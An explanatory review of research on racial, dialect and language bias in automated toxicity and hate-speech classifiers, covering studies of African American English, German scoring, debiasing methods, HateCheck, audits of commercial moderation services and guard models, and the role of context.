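Sap and colleagues examined two collections of tweets that crowd workers had labelled. The Davidson dataset, from 2017, has about 25,000 tweets found by searching for terms from a public list of hate speech. The Founta dataset, from 2018, has about 100,000 and includes more ordinary tweets. In both, tweets that resembled African American English (AAE) were more likely to be labelled as toxic. AAE had a correlation of 0.42 with the label "offensive" in the Davidson dataset and 0.35 with "abusive" in the Founta dataset.

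They then trained a classifier on each dataset and tested it on tweets left out of training. The Davidson classifier wrongly labelled 46.3 per cent of inoffensive AAE tweets as offensive, compared with 9.0 per cent of those in white-aligned English (English that Blodgett's model associates with white areas). The Founta classifier wrongly labelled 26.0 per cent of AAE tweets as abusive, compared with 4.5 per cent of white-aligned tweets.

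The figure of 46.3 per cent is often quoted, but it is based on very few tweets. Xia, Field and Tsvetkov (2020), in *Demoting Racial Bias in Hate Speech Detection*, split the Davidson dataset in the same way and found that annotators had marked 97 per cent of the AAE tweets in the test portion as toxic, leaving only 49 non-toxic ones. With so few tweets, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 33 to 60 per cent, which is still far above 9 per cent. Xia and colleagues think such rates are underestimates, because annotators probably marked many harmless AAE tweets as offensive, so flagging those tweets doesn't count as a false positive.

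The gap was smaller on tweets that had not been chosen for abusive content. When Sap and colleagues ran the Davidson classifier on a large general collection, it gave AAE tweets an average 38.7 per cent probability of being offensive and white-aligned tweets 18.5 per cent. In another collection, where users had reported their own race, the averages were 20.0 per cent for African American users and 13.5 per cent for white users. The correlation between Perspective's scores and AAE was 0.45 in the Founta dataset but 0.06 in random tweets, and the correlation between its scores and being African American was 0.04.

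Davidson and colleagues extended the comparison to five datasets and trained a simple word-based classifier on each. They ran the classifiers on 1.1 million tweets from users whose language was mostly Black-aligned and 14.5 million from users whose language was mostly white-aligned, drawing repeated samples of 1,000. The table gives one label from each dataset.

| Who labelled the training tweets | Label | Black-aligned tweets given it | White-aligned tweets given it | Ratio |
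|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two researchers, with an outside reviewer | Sexism | 8.3% | 4.8% | 1.7 |
| Feminist and anti-racism activists | Sexism | 2.3% | 1.2% | 2.0 |
| US crowd workers (Davidson dataset) | Offensive | 17.3% | 6.5% | 2.7 |
| Researchers | Harassment | 3.2% | 2.3% | 1.4 |
| Crowd workers, 48% of them in Venezuela (Founta dataset) | Abusive | 17.8% | 8.0% | 2.2 |

The activists' labels produced as large a gap as most of the others, so recruiting annotators who care about racism did not prevent it. The only label that the classifier clearly gave more often to white-aligned tweets was "racism" in the first dataset, at 0.3 per cent compared with 0.1 per cent of Black-aligned tweets. Most of the racist examples in that dataset were anti-Muslim, so the classifier had few examples of anti-Black racism to learn from.

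### Are the extra flags wrong?

Nobody had checked whether the millions of tweets in Davidson and colleagues' comparison were abusive. The table therefore shows how often the classifiers flagged each group, which is not the same as how often they flagged it wrongly. The share of a group's comments that a classifier flags is

flag rate = prevalence × share of abuse caught + (1 − prevalence) × false-positive rate.

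Suppose a classifier catches 80 per cent of abusive comments and wrongly flags 5 per cent of all other comments, whichever group wrote them. If 2 per cent of one group's comments are abusive, the classifier flags 6.5 per cent of that group's comments. If 10 per cent of another group's comments are abusive, it flags 12.5 per cent. The second group's comments are flagged almost twice as often, although the classifier's detection and false-positive rates are the same for both groups.

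A real difference in abuse is unlikely to account for most of the gap in the 2019 results. The classifier trained on the Davidson dataset flagged 22.2 per cent of Black-aligned tweets as hate or offensive, compared with 8.4 per cent of white-aligned ones. Davidson and colleagues cite an estimate that between 0.1 and 3 per cent of tweets are abusive, depending on the kind of abuse. If 6 per cent of the Black-aligned tweets were abusive, twice the top of that range, and the classifier caught all of them, it would still have wrongly flagged 16.2 of the remaining 94 per cent, a false-positive rate of 17 per cent. With the same prevalence, the rate for white-aligned tweets could not be above 9 per cent, even if every flag was a mistake.

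This calculation assumes the rule allows swearing. In the Davidson dataset, "offensive" covers rude words whether or not anyone is attacked, so many of these flags would be correct on a site that bans profanity.

Ghimire's more recent test has the same weakness. He ran toxic-bert, a public classifier trained on one of Jigsaw's datasets, on 10,000 AAE tweets and 10,000 in standard English. The average toxicity score was 0.28 for AAE and 0.15 for standard English, and the average "identity hate" score was almost nine times as high for AAE. Ghimire calculated false-positive rates by treating every tweet as harmless, but admits that some may not have been. He also did not control for profanity. The median AAE tweet scored only about 0.05, so a minority of high-scoring tweets pulled up the average, as one would expect if the classifier was reacting to particular words.

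### Swearing, grammar and biased labels

Davidson and colleagues tried to control for swearing by comparing tweets that contained the same word. Among tweets with the word "bitch", the Founta classifier flagged more than 99 per cent of both dialect groups as hateful or abusive, but it called Black-aligned ones hateful 2.7 times as often. The word alone was enough to get a tweet flagged, and dialect affected only which of the two labels it received. Among tweets with the n-word spelled with a final "a", which many Black speakers use without hostility, the Davidson classifier labelled Black-aligned ones "hate" slightly less often.

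These two words cannot explain the whole gap. At most 4 per cent of Black-aligned tweets contained either one, compared with roughly 0.6 per cent of white-aligned tweets. Even if the classifier flagged every such tweet, they would account for only about a quarter of the difference between 22.2 and 8.4 per cent. Other swear words probably account for more of it. *Challenges in Automated Debiasing for Toxic Language Detection* (Zhou, Sap and colleagues, 2021) found that a stronger classifier trained on the Founta dataset flagged 65 per cent of the tweets that contained ordinary swear words but were marked harmless by annotators.

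Harris, Halevy and colleagues (2022), in *Exploring the Role of Grammar and Word Choice in Bias*, tested the effect of swearing more directly. They used software to replace the swear words in about 6,000 AAE tweets with milder words of similar meaning, such as "butt" for "ass". A classifier trained on the Davidson dataset labelled 96 per cent of the original tweets offensive and 64 per cent of the edited ones. With a classifier trained on the Founta dataset, the share labelled hateful fell from 28 to 5 per cent and the share labelled abusive fell from 68 to 51 per cent. Bose, Pandey and Fund, in *[Re] Exploring the Role of Grammar and Word Choice in Bias*, repeated the swearing experiment and broadly confirmed the result, though the size of the effect depended on how they replaced the words.

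Something besides swearing was still raising the scores. Harris and colleagues checked 50 edited tweets by hand and judged that 78 per cent had lost all their swear words and kept their meaning. Even if the Davidson classifier flagged all the failed edits, it must also have flagged about half of the successful ones. Some of those tweets may have been real insults, but others plainly weren't, such as "Nah you my man bruh", which one classifier labelled offensive and the other abusive.

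Harris and colleagues also tested whether grammar had an effect. They sorted AAE tweets by four kinds of construction, including the habitual "be" in "he be working out" and the use of "ain't". The Davidson classifier labelled 25 to 29 per cent of each kind offensive, compared with 28 per cent of all the AAE tweets, and they concluded that these constructions had little effect. But they had no matching set of tweets in standard English, so they could not tell whether grammar or spelling makes AAE tweets in general more likely to be labelled offensive. Their result shows only that AAE tweets with these constructions are labelled offensive about as often as other AAE tweets. *A Comprehensive View of the Biases of Toxicity and Sentiment Analysis Methods* (Resende, 2024) compared six scoring methods on tweets, YouTube text and transcribed interviews, controlling for grammar, types of word and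 meaning. Most of the methods were still biased against AAE in most settings.

The classifiers may have learned this bias from annotators who didn't recognise the dialect. Sap and colleagues tested this idea on 1,351 tweets with three separate groups of workers. The first group saw only the tweet, the second also saw its likely dialect, and the third saw the tweet and its author's likely race. Workers said that an AAE tweet could offend someone in 42.5 per cent of ratings in the first group, 33.1 per cent in the second and 30.1 per cent in the third. They said that they were personally offended in 26.9, 23.2 and 18.0 per cent of ratings respectively, and only the difference between the first and third groups was statistically significant.

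However, besides naming the dialect, the instructions told workers that certain words, including the n-word ending in "a", are considered harmless in AAE. Some workers may have just followed that hint or tried not to seem prejudiced. The sample also included tweets that earlier annotators had called hateful, and the experiment had no independent check on which ones were, so workers may have excused some real abuse along with the harmless slang.

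The effects of swearing and of biased labels are hard to separate because they overlap. If an annotator labels "his ass" as an insult, the classifier learns that "ass" is a sign of abuse, and a test will then show that swearing explains the gap in scores. On a site that permits swearing, the gap is still a fault in the classifier even if swearing explains it.

### Newer systems

*Not Safe for All* (Kim, Choi and Kim, 2026) used matched pairs to test three filters that check requests to image generators. GPT-5.4 rewrote each of 2,400 harmless and 2,216 harmful image descriptions, originally in standard American English, in five dialects. The table shows the share of AAE and standard versions that each filter flagged.

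| Filter | Harmless, standard | Harmless, AAE | Harmful, standard | Harmful, AAE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NSFW-T | 15.6% | 32.4% | 71.6% | 88.1% |
| LatentGuard | 3.8% | 8.1% | 37.3% | 52.4% |
| OpenAI's moderation endpoint | 0.2% | 0.1% | 30.0% | 26.9% |

NSFW-T, an open-source classifier, flagged harmless descriptions twice as often in AAE as in standard English. It scored a description of a boy on a skateboard 0.05 in standard English and 0.92 in AAE. To test whether it was reacting to any unfamiliar text, Kim and colleagues added random typos to the standard versions until they differed from the originals about as much as the dialect versions did, according to a language model. The typos barely changed NSFW-T's false-positive rate. For LatentGuard, they accounted for most of the increase on harmless descriptions.

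Flagging rates also differed between dialects. NSFW-T flagged 43.8 per cent of harmless descriptions in Chicano English but only 8 per cent in Jamaican English, about half its rate for standard English. A developer who tests only AAE can't assume the result holds for other dialects.

OpenAI's endpoint did not over-flag AAE. It was slightly worse at catching harmful descriptions in AAE, and typos accounted for about a third of that drop. This is encouraging, but the harmless descriptions covered tame subjects such as skateboards, unmade beds and people eating pizza. Standard English produced only about five false positives in 2,400, so the test could hardly have found a problem with angry or profane speech, where the older studies found problems. No native speakers checked the translations, and GPT-5.4 sometimes added to the meaning. In one AAE version, "exhausted" became "tired as hell".

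For general language models, the evidence is less direct. Faisal, Rahman and Anastasopoulos (2024), in *Dialectal Toxicity Detection*, had three small open models rate the toxicity of statements in 60 language varieties, including ten software-generated English dialects. The models scored 96 to 98 per cent on English for "dialectal consistency", which measures how little their accuracy changes between standard English and a dialect. This score reveals little about false positives, because a model that missed ten attacks in standard English and wrongly flagged ten harmless comments in AAE would have the same accuracy in both and a perfect consistency score. The models also agreed with human ratings only about half the time.

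*From a River in Gilead to the Inference Distributions* (2026) gives some reason for concern about larger models. Of ten language models from several parts of the world, nine associated AAE with negative traits when judging a possible neighbour, and all ten did when judging a possible roommate. But a model that associates a speaker with negative traits won't necessarily flag that person's posts, especially if its instructions include a detailed policy.

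The gap therefore persists in at least some classifiers that people can still download, while OpenAI's endpoint showed no sign of it on mild text. None of these newer tests measured how often current guard models, such as gpt-oss-safeguard, wrongly flag real posts by AAE speakers, so they don't show whether a site's new system has the problem found in 2019.

### German and other languages

Comparing the scores of a text and its translation can reveal the same fault. In *Toxic Bias*, Nogara, Pierri and colleagues (2025) found that Perspective gave German text much higher toxicity scores than text in other languages. On average, a moderator using the scores for German tweets would act against four times as many tweets, and four times as many users, as one using the scores for their English translations.

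Nogara and colleagues conclude that Perspective's multilingual model causes the higher scores for German. They compared each text with its own translation, so the gap is unlikely to come from Germans discussing nastier subjects. The result held across different topics and sources of data, so an unusually hostile set of tweets is also an unlikely cause. It also held across different translations, so one translator's habit of softening insults can't account for it.

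The comparison does not show how many of the German flags were wrong. If Perspective flags a German tweet but not a faithful English translation, either verdict could be the mistaken one. The inconsistency is still a problem for a site with readers in both languages, because a single threshold is much stricter for German speakers. Researchers who used Perspective to compare online hostility between countries may have mistaken this difference in scoring for a difference in how hostile Germans are.

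OpenAI's endpoint did not show a similar penalty in the image-description test, although the German text was machine-translated. It flagged about ten of the 2,400 harmless descriptions in standard German and five in English, and it caught roughly the same share of harmful ones in both languages. Dialect was again a problem, as the endpoint caught 31.9 per cent of harmful descriptions in standard German but 24.1 per cent in Bavarian, and 27.7 per cent in standard Arabic but 25.2 per cent in Egyptian Arabic. It wrongly flagged harmless descriptions no more often in Bavarian than in standard German.

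### Attempts to repair the bias

The simplest fix is to tell annotators a comment's likely dialect, as Sap and colleagues did. This costs little if a company is already collecting labels, but it relies on a model's guess about the dialect and may lead annotators to excuse real abuse. *Handling Bias in Toxic Speech Detection* (2022), a survey of the field, warns that the dialect information can also encourage annotators' prejudices rather than suppress them. This is plausible, since Sap and colleagues later found that annotators' beliefs affect how they rate African American English.

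Xia and colleagues left the labels alone and changed the training. Their system has a part that turns each tweet into numbers, a classifier that uses those numbers to predict abuse, and an adversary that uses them to guess whether the tweet is in AAE. After ordinary training, the first two parts learn to minimise

α × (error in predicting abuse) + (1 − α) × (distance of the adversary's guess from 0.5),

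where 0.5 means the adversary has no idea. They set α at 0.05, which puts nearly all the weight on hiding the dialect.

On the Founta dataset, training the classifier to remove information about dialect reduced the share of harmless African American English (AAE) tweets called abusive from 20.9 to 17.7 per cent, while overall accuracy fell from 81.2 to 80.3 per cent. On the Davidson dataset, the false-positive rate rose from 38.3 to 42.6 per cent. Xia and colleagues attribute the rise to the tiny number of harmless AAE tweets in that test, but the rate also rose slightly on a separate set of 20,000 AAE tweets that they assumed to be harmless. Training for longer removed more information about dialect and eventually made the classifier much worse at finding abuse. When most AAE tweets in the training data carry a toxic label, dialect helps predict the labels, so a classifier can't ignore it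 without matching fewer of them.

Zhou and colleagues compared three other methods on the Founta dataset. Debiased training adds a helper model that sees only the tweet's estimated dialect, so that the main model relies less on dialect. Developers then discard the helper. Filtering keeps only the third of the training tweets whose labels were hardest for a model to predict. For relabelling, they used GPT-3 to translate AAE tweets labelled toxic into white-aligned English, and changed the label to non-toxic if a classifier rated the translation harmless. The last three columns of the table come from 12,000 tweets whose authors had reported their race.

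| Method | F1 | False-positive rate on AAE | White authors' tweets flagged | Black authors' tweets flagged | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 0.923 | 16.8% | 7.2% | 12.6% | 1.74 |
| Debiased training | 0.923 | 16.1% | 7.5% | 12.6% | 1.67 |
| Filtering | 0.926 | 13.7% | 6.4% | 11.7% | 1.84 |
| Relabelling | 0.916 | 12.7% | 6.9% | 10.6% | 1.53 |

Filtering lowered the false-positive rate on AAE and slightly improved F1. But it reduced flags on white authors' tweets by a larger proportion than flags on Black authors' tweets, so the ratio between them got worse. A developer who used only inferred dialect would have missed this.

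Relabelling helped most on both measures, although it changed only 954 of 8,260 labels. The small drop in F1 may not mean the classifier got worse, because the test labels contain the same bias that relabelling tries to remove. But the method is crude. Three of the researchers reviewed 50 of the changed labels and agreed with 84 per cent on average, which suggests that about one change in six was a mistake. A translation can also remove an insult along with the dialect, and the classifier would then label the text non-toxic. Zhou and colleagues advise against using GPT-3 this way in real systems.

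A version of debiased training aimed at swear words had a much clearer drawback. It reduced false positives on harmless tweets with swear words from 65 to 44 per cent, but overall accuracy fell from 94.2 to 89.7 per cent. Some of the drop in accuracy may again come from biased test labels, but swear words are also common in real abuse.

Kim and colleagues got better results by adding dialect to the training data. A filter trained only on standard English had false-positive rates that differed by an average of 11.5 percentage points between standard English and the dialects. Training on equal amounts of all six varieties removed the difference, and even 1 per cent of dialect examples reduced it to about 0.1 points. Their task was unusually easy, since the harmless texts were photo captions and the harmful ones came from a separate collection of dangerous requests, and the best filters got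 almost every example right. Dialect also didn't affect the labels, because each translation kept the label of the original. Adding more AAE tweets to the Davidson dataset, with 97 per cent of them labelled toxic, would probably make the bias worse.

A site could instead set a higher threshold for comments in AAE. Sabadin, Harding and Kingston (2026) point out in *Harm Is Behavioural, Moderation Is Lexical* that making a system less sensitive to a dialect also reduces protection for the people who speak it. Harris and colleagues make a related point about abuse within Black communities, such as harassment of Black women or Black LGBT people. Many false positives make this abuse harder to find, and a higher threshold would miss it more often.

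Zhou and colleagues recommend asking people to write the matched pairs and recruiting AAE speakers or experts to label the data. Recruiting annotators by race alone may not be enough, since Black and white participants in the later survey gave AAE posts similar ratings. Annotators need to know the dialect and be told in their instructions whether the site allows swearing.

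## Testing harmless speech that looks abusive and abuse that looks harmless

Harmless writing can contain the same words as abuse because of the writer's dialect or purpose. A gay man who calls his friends "my queers" is using a reclaimed slur, a word that others use as an insult but members of the group use without hostility. A reader who replies "Anyone who writes 'immigrants are vermin' should be ashamed" is using counter-speech, which quotes or describes hate to oppose it. A woman who tells her neighbours what a stranger shouted at her may also have to repeat the insult.

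Implicit hate looks harmless because it demeans a group without slurs, swearing or open insults, often through a stereotype, a joke or a code word. *Lost in Moderation* (Hartmann, Oueslati and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a sentence that contains no offensive words but claims that people's worth depends on how much melanin their skin contains.

Classifiers flag harmless speech and miss abuse because they learn which words tend to go with which labels. Suppose a slur appears in 1,000 training comments. Annotators marked 960 as hateful and 40 as harmless because the writers were reclaiming the word. A model that flags all 1,000 is right 96 per cent of the time. Learning to separate the two uses could raise its accuracy on these comments by at most four percentage points, and it has only 40 harmless examples to learn from. Suppose also that the word "lucky" appears in 5,000 harmless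 comments and 20 hateful ones. The model will learn to associate "lucky" with harmless comments, and will give a low toxicity score to a sneer about how lucky a minority group is to be here.

### HateCheck's contrasting pairs

An ordinary test set has much the same mix of comments as the training data, so the model in this example would again score 96 per cent while getting every reclaimed use wrong. Paul Röttger and colleagues published HateCheck in 2021 to expose such failures. Its 3,728 short English test cases are sorted into 29 functional tests, each checking one ability, such as recognising a reclaimed slur or a statement that negates hate. The team chose the tests after reviewing earlier research and interviewing people from civil society, and annotators then checked the cases.

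Many of the hateful cases have harmless counterparts that contain the same word. Sabadin and colleagues reproduce several, including these two pairs.

| Shared word | Hateful | Not hateful |
|---|---|---|
| queer | "That's only natural for a queer like you." | "We fought hard for queer rights." |
| fucking | "What is it with you fucking women?" | "That's a great fucking idea." |

A classifier that flags both sentences in a pair is probably reacting to the word they share. Classifying both correctly doesn't prove that it distinguishes them by meaning, because the sentences also differ in other ways. For example, "like you" suggests that the writer is addressing someone.

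In 2021, Röttger's team tested two research models and two commercial services, one of them Perspective. All four classified most of the reclaimed slurs as hateful, with accuracy ranging from about 18 to 40 per cent, and the commercial services did worst. But they all handled harmless swearing almost perfectly. Sabadin and colleagues suggest that the training data contained plenty of friendly swearing but few slurs used in solidarity. Perspective had fewer weaknesses overall than the research models, though it also did poorly on counter-speech and negated hate.

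A site's own error rate will look much better than these figures because most comments contain no slurs. If one comment in 10,000 contains a reclaimed slur, a classifier that wrongly flags all of them will barely raise the overall false-positive rate, even though it flags the people who write those comments every time they use one.

### An audit of five commercial services

Hartmann and colleagues tested whether commercial moderation services have the same faults. Between March and August 2024, they sent more than five million queries to Amazon Comprehend, Google's Natural Language API, Microsoft's Azure Content Moderator, OpenAI's moderation endpoint and Perspective. They ran the main tests twice, a few months apart, and got consistent results.

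They used four datasets that other researchers had labelled. ToxiGen contains implicit hate, much of it machine-written and some of it meant to fool classifiers, while the Social Bias Inference Corpus (SBIC) contains implicit hate and stereotypes written by people. The hate in the other two is mostly explicit. HateXplain consists of short posts, while Civil Comments has longer ones that average 48 words. Because the services use different categories, the researchers took the highest score among the categories that best matched each dataset.

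The table gives the results for ToxiGen and HateXplain. OpenAI's printed accuracy on ToxiGen contradicts its printed error rates, so those two cells are empty.

| Service | ToxiGen: harmless texts flagged | ToxiGen: hateful texts missed | HateXplain: harmless texts flagged | HateXplain: hateful texts missed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon | 7.2% | 51.9% | 44.2% | 20.0% |
| Google | 39.1% | 35.5% | 76.8% | 4.0% |
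| Microsoft | 16.4% | 63.9% | 61.2% | 10.3% |
| OpenAI | | | 41.1% | 8.9% |
| Perspective | 1.2% | 75.4% | 42.3% | 20.6% |

The reversal is clearest in Perspective's results. On ToxiGen it flagged almost no harmless text but caught only a quarter of the hate. On HateXplain it caught four fifths of the hate but also flagged more than two fifths of the harmless posts. A buyer who saw only one of these false-positive rates would misjudge how readily Perspective flags harmless speech.

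Changing the threshold would not solve this. Perspective's ROC area on ToxiGen was 0.829, so its scores help separate coded hatred from harmless text, but most coded hatred scores too low to be flagged. A lower threshold would catch more of it, but would also raise the share of harmless posts flagged in data like HateXplain above the current 42.3 per cent.

Some of ToxiGen's texts were meant to fool classifiers, so miss rates on it are probably higher than they would be on a real site. But miss rates were also high on SBIC, where Perspective missed 55 per cent of the hateful texts and OpenAI's endpoint missed 53.4 per cent. Amazon did better, missing 25.1 per cent and wrongly flagging 12.9 per cent. The long, explicit comments in Civil Comments were much easier to classify. Amazon's two error rates there were both about 8 per cent, while Perspective wrongly flagged 3.3 per cent and missed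 20.9 per cent. But Perspective's developer, Jigsaw, published that dataset and may have trained Perspective on similar comments.

Hartmann and colleagues used SHAP to find out why the services failed. SHAP hides words in a text and estimates how much each one contributes to the score. Words such as "lucky", "health" and "brave" helped hateful statements escape detection, while slurs and the names of groups raised the scores of harmless posts.

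Two of the researchers then read a sample of 928 supposed false positives and 1,086 supposed false negatives and sorted them by cause. Implicit hate accounted for 19 to 28 per cent of the false negatives, depending on the service. Counter-speech accounted for 6 to 9 per cent of the false positives, and reclaimed language for up to 10 per cent. These last two shares depend partly on how much counter-speech and reclaimed language the datasets contain, so they do not show how often a service flags either one.

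The readers also disagreed with some of the labels. They thought 13 per cent of Perspective's supposed false positives were hateful, and they were unsure about another 11 per cent. Even if all of those flags were correct, Perspective would still have wrongly flagged roughly a third of the harmless HateXplain posts. The readers marked between 19 and 30 per cent of the supposed misses as harmless or unsure, although "unsure" also covered errors they could not explain.

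An insulting generalisation about immigrants and an argument against immigration may both be calm and free of slurs and swearing. A classifier trained to catch more implicit hate using labels that careful readers dispute may learn to flag the argument as well.

The audit also describes the systems as they were in 2024. At the time, OpenAI's endpoint ran an older model than the one the company released that September, and the other companies may have changed their systems since.

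### Posts about racism and jokes between friends

Labelled datasets rarely identify posts in which people describe their own lives. In *People who share encounters with racism are silenced online*, Lee, Gligoric and colleagues (2024) tested five widely used moderation algorithms on real posts from a social media platform for neighbours. The algorithms came from major online platforms and included the newest large language models at the time. All five disproportionately flagged posts in which users described being targets of racism, and so did human users of the platform.

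The negative tone of these posts does not explain the result. *Won't you be my neighbor?*, Lee's (2023) dissertation on the same subject, drew on millions of posts and compared disclosures of racial discrimination with negative experiences unrelated to race. Both algorithms and people censored the disclosures more. The wording may still explain much of what the algorithms did, because an account of racism usually names a group and may quote the insult. Neighbours could also have had another motive, since a post about racism in their street can read as an accusation against them.

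Higher flag rates are not automatically wrongful, as the comparison of dialects showed. But few sites forbid people to say that someone racially abused them, so most of the extra flags are likely to be false positives. Users and algorithms often agree about these posts, so a site that checks its classifier against user reports might wrongly conclude that the classifier is working.

Removing posts also harms people who see it happen. In a follow-up experiment, Lee and colleagues found that witnessing this kind of suppression gave Black Americans a more negative view of the community and their place in it. Lee reports that onlookers also felt more alienated from the platform.

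The researchers then reframed the guidelines on what users should flag, without changing the software. People across the political spectrum became less likely to silence the disclosures, even though people's values strongly affect their views on removal. This fix is unusually easy to make, but it changed how people behave. An operator could put similar guidance into a language model's prompt and would have to test separately whether the model followed it.

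Classifiers can also mistake friendly insults for abuse. Sabadin and colleagues summarise a 2021 study by Dias Oliva, Antonialli and Gomes, *Fighting Hate Speech, Silencing Drag Queens?*, which used Perspective to score tweets by prominent drag queens in the United States. Perspective rated a substantial number of these accounts more toxic than white nationalists' accounts. Dias Oliva and colleagues attribute this to "mock impoliteness", friendly insults that people trade to cope with the hostility they meet elsewhere.

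The scores in this comparison may be fairly accurate predictions of outsiders' reactions, since many strangers would find a drag queen's banter rude. But they fail as a measure of hostility, because a white nationalist who avoids slurs and swearing can get a low score while promoting hatred. Account averages also don't show how many of the drag queens' tweets a site would have removed at a given threshold.

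### Language models on the same tests

Large language models might do better than the classifiers of 2021 because they were trained on far more text, including a great deal of counter-speech. *A Modular Taxonomy for Hate Speech Definitions* (2025) tested three open models, Llama-3, Mistral and Flan-T5, on HateCheck without further training. It gave the models various definitions of hate speech and averaged their errors across the definitions.

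Llama-3, Flan-T5 and Mistral misclassified most counter-speech that quotes hate in order to condemn it, with error rates of 93.8, 84.8 and 76.6 per cent respectively. They did somewhat better when the writer referred to the hate without quoting it, with error rates of 80.5, 68.9 and 42.1 per cent. On reclaimed slurs, Llama-3 was wrong in 70.7 per cent of cases and Flan-T5 in 48.3 per cent, but this test was not among Mistral's twelve worst.

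The models differed more on implicit insults. Mistral missed 42.5 per cent of them and Flan-T5 28.9 per cent, while Llama-3 missed few enough that this test was not among its twelve worst. Llama-3's nine highest error rates were all on tests of content that HateCheck labels non-hateful, so it caught coded hatred partly because it tended to flag anything that resembled hate. Some of those nine error rates would matter little to a site with a broad rule against abuse. For example, HateCheck labels an insult to an individual non-hateful because it does not attack a protected group, but many sites would want to remove it.

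*Policy Over Purpose*, an audit from November 2026, tests separately whether a model recognises that a writer has reclaimed a slur and whether it then allows the post. HateCheck's verdicts combine the two. The audit covered three slurs, which it calls the N-word, F-word and B-word. Models that recognised reclaimed uses with reasonable accuracy still tended to treat them as hateful. OpenAI's moderation endpoint often gave high scores for hate and harassment to posts that were probably reclaimed uses, and the guard model WildGuard flagged every reclaimed example as a harmful request.

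Specialised models had no consistent advantage at the recognition task. ShieldGemma did better than the general Gemma models, GPT-4o was slightly ahead of OpenAI's endpoint, and Llama Guard 3 and Llama 3 were practically tied. One weakness of these comparisons is that "reclaimed" does not mean "permitted", since a post can contain a reclaimed slur and still harass someone. That could justify some of the high scores, but hardly a flag on every example. A policy should specify whether reclaimed slurs are allowed, because even a model that can recognise them can be expected to block them if its rule simply bans slurs.

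### Eleven languages

In October 2026, Sabadin and colleagues compared automated systems with native speakers in eleven languages. They used HateCheck for English and *Multilingual HateCheck* (2022) for the other ten. The multilingual version leaves out reclaimed slurs because most of its languages have no direct equivalents, so the harmless cases outside English were mainly counter-speech, negated hate, swearing and mentions of groups. Each language had about 900 harmless cases and 140 cases of implicit hate.

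The researchers tested five open systems: a list of offensive words, a multilingual toxicity classifier, a small and a larger version of the guard model Qwen3Guard, and the guard model PolyGuard. They asked whether each system could rank implicit hate above the harmless cases as reliably as an individual native speaker could tell the two apart. They measured people by balanced accuracy, the average of the share of hateful cases and the share of harmless cases that a person gets right. They measured the systems by the area under the ROC curve, except for the word list, which gives no scores. The two measures are equal for yes-or-no verdicts, but the ROC area takes into account a system's whole ranking, so the comparison favors the software.

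Even so, 51 of the 55 combinations of system and language fell reliably short of the native speakers, by between 6 and 55 percentage points. The four exceptions were PolyGuard in Dutch and three systems in French. The guard models matched the French speakers only because those speakers disagreed so much with the official labels, marking 55 per cent of the supposedly harmless cases as hateful.

The table shows both kinds of error for the two strongest systems in five of the languages. The Hindi cases are in the Latin alphabet, which many people use to write Hindi informally online.

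| Language | Harmless cases flagged, larger Qwen3Guard | Harmless cases flagged, PolyGuard | Implicit hate missed, larger Qwen3Guard | Implicit hate missed, PolyGuard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | 26.2% | 60.7% | 8.6% | 0.7% |
| Spanish | 30.5% | 63.5% | 9.3% | 4.3% |
| Polish | 31.1% | 63.9% | 18.6% | 2.9% |
| Arabic | 28.7% | 69.0% | 63.4% | 15.9% |
| Hindi | 19.9% | 56.7% | 77.1% | 40.0% |

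PolyGuard missed only one case of implicit hate in English, but it flagged three fifths of the harmless cases that resembled it. In Arabic it flagged more harmless cases than in any other language and still missed nearly 16 per cent of the hate. The larger Qwen3Guard flagged the fewest harmless cases in Hindi, but it also missed most of the hate in that language. An auditor who reported only false positives would conclude that this system treats Hindi speakers best.

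A larger model improved results in most languages, but not much in Arabic and not at all in Hindi. The average ROC area across the other nine languages rose from 0.65 for the small Qwen3Guard to 0.81 for the larger one. It rose only from 0.55 to 0.59 in Arabic and stayed at 0.54 in Hindi, barely better than guessing. Native speakers scored 0.86 in Arabic and 0.92 in Hindi on the same cases. PolyGuard did no better in these two languages, although its training data included both.

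Even a system that was equally accurate in all eleven languages would show some gap between its best and worst results by chance. Sabadin and colleagues estimated the size of that gap by shuffling the results between languages. For the larger Qwen3Guard, the gap in missed hate was 68.6 points, compared with 23.5 expected by chance. Its gap in wrongly flagged cases was 11.2 points, compared with 11.6 expected, so there is no evidence that it over-flags some languages more than others.

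Two of the three authors founded Tuteliq, a company that develops systems for detecting harmful behaviour online, and the third is an adviser to it. Their paper argues that systems should judge what a message does instead of which words it contains, and Tuteliq would benefit if customers agreed. They did not test any Tuteliq product, and they used public test cases and openly available models. They acknowledge that their results show only that existing systems fall short, and that they have not yet tested whether judging behaviour works better.

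The test also put the guard models at a disadvantage because they were built to check requests to chatbots under a broad safety policy. An operator who gave a model a detailed hate-speech rule might get fewer wrongful flags. But HateCheck has been public since 2021, so some of the systems may have seen the English cases in training and scored higher as a result.

### Adding the conversation, the speaker or the target

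The obvious remedy is to give the classifier more information about the situation, and sometimes nothing else could work. Sabadin and colleagues imagine the message "don't tell your mum about our chats" sent to a 13-year-old by either an unknown adult or an older sibling planning a surprise present. Only the sender and the rest of the conversation distinguish grooming from kindness. "See you later, queers" is similarly hard to judge without knowing whether the writer is leaving a friend's party or taunting strangers.

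Missing context does not explain most of the failures on HateCheck, though. The annotators saw the same isolated sentences as the systems, and in English they separated hateful from harmless cases with a balanced accuracy of 0.99. That figure is high partly because the suite kept only the cases on which most annotators agreed. Still, a reader can understand a sentence like "We fought hard for queer rights" without seeing the writer's profile. If people can judge a set of posts from the words alone and the classifier cannot, the classifier needs better training or a better rule. If people also fail, the operator should consider adding context.

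Seeing the surrounding conversation helps a classifier most with counter-speech and sarcasm. A reply such as "Yes, because that worked so well in 1938" may be an attack or a defence, depending on the post it answers. But the longer input also contains more abusive words, so a model that already flags nine out of ten comments quoting hate may do even worse when it receives the hateful post alongside the reply, unless it distinguishes one author's words from the other's. An operator should therefore measure counter-speech errors with and without the conversation to check whether it helps.

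Information about the target can settle cases where the words are plainly insulting but the relationship is not hostile, such as mock impoliteness between two drag queens who follow each other. But knowing that two people have a relationship is weaker evidence than it seems, because abusers often know their targets, including as friends or former partners.

*Challenger at MultiPRIDE* (2026) describes a shared task that can test whether information about the speaker helps classifiers identify reclaimed LGBTQ+ slurs in Italian, Spanish and English tweets. In one track, teams get only the text, and in the other they may also use information about the author, such as the profile description. Comparing the tracks should show how much this information adds, but the data limit how far any result will generalise. *KIT-TIP-NLP at MultiPride* (2026), another entry, reports that there are few examples,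 that reclaimed uses are much rarer than other uses, and that people reclaim slurs differently in different languages and cultures. That team used a separate threshold for each language.

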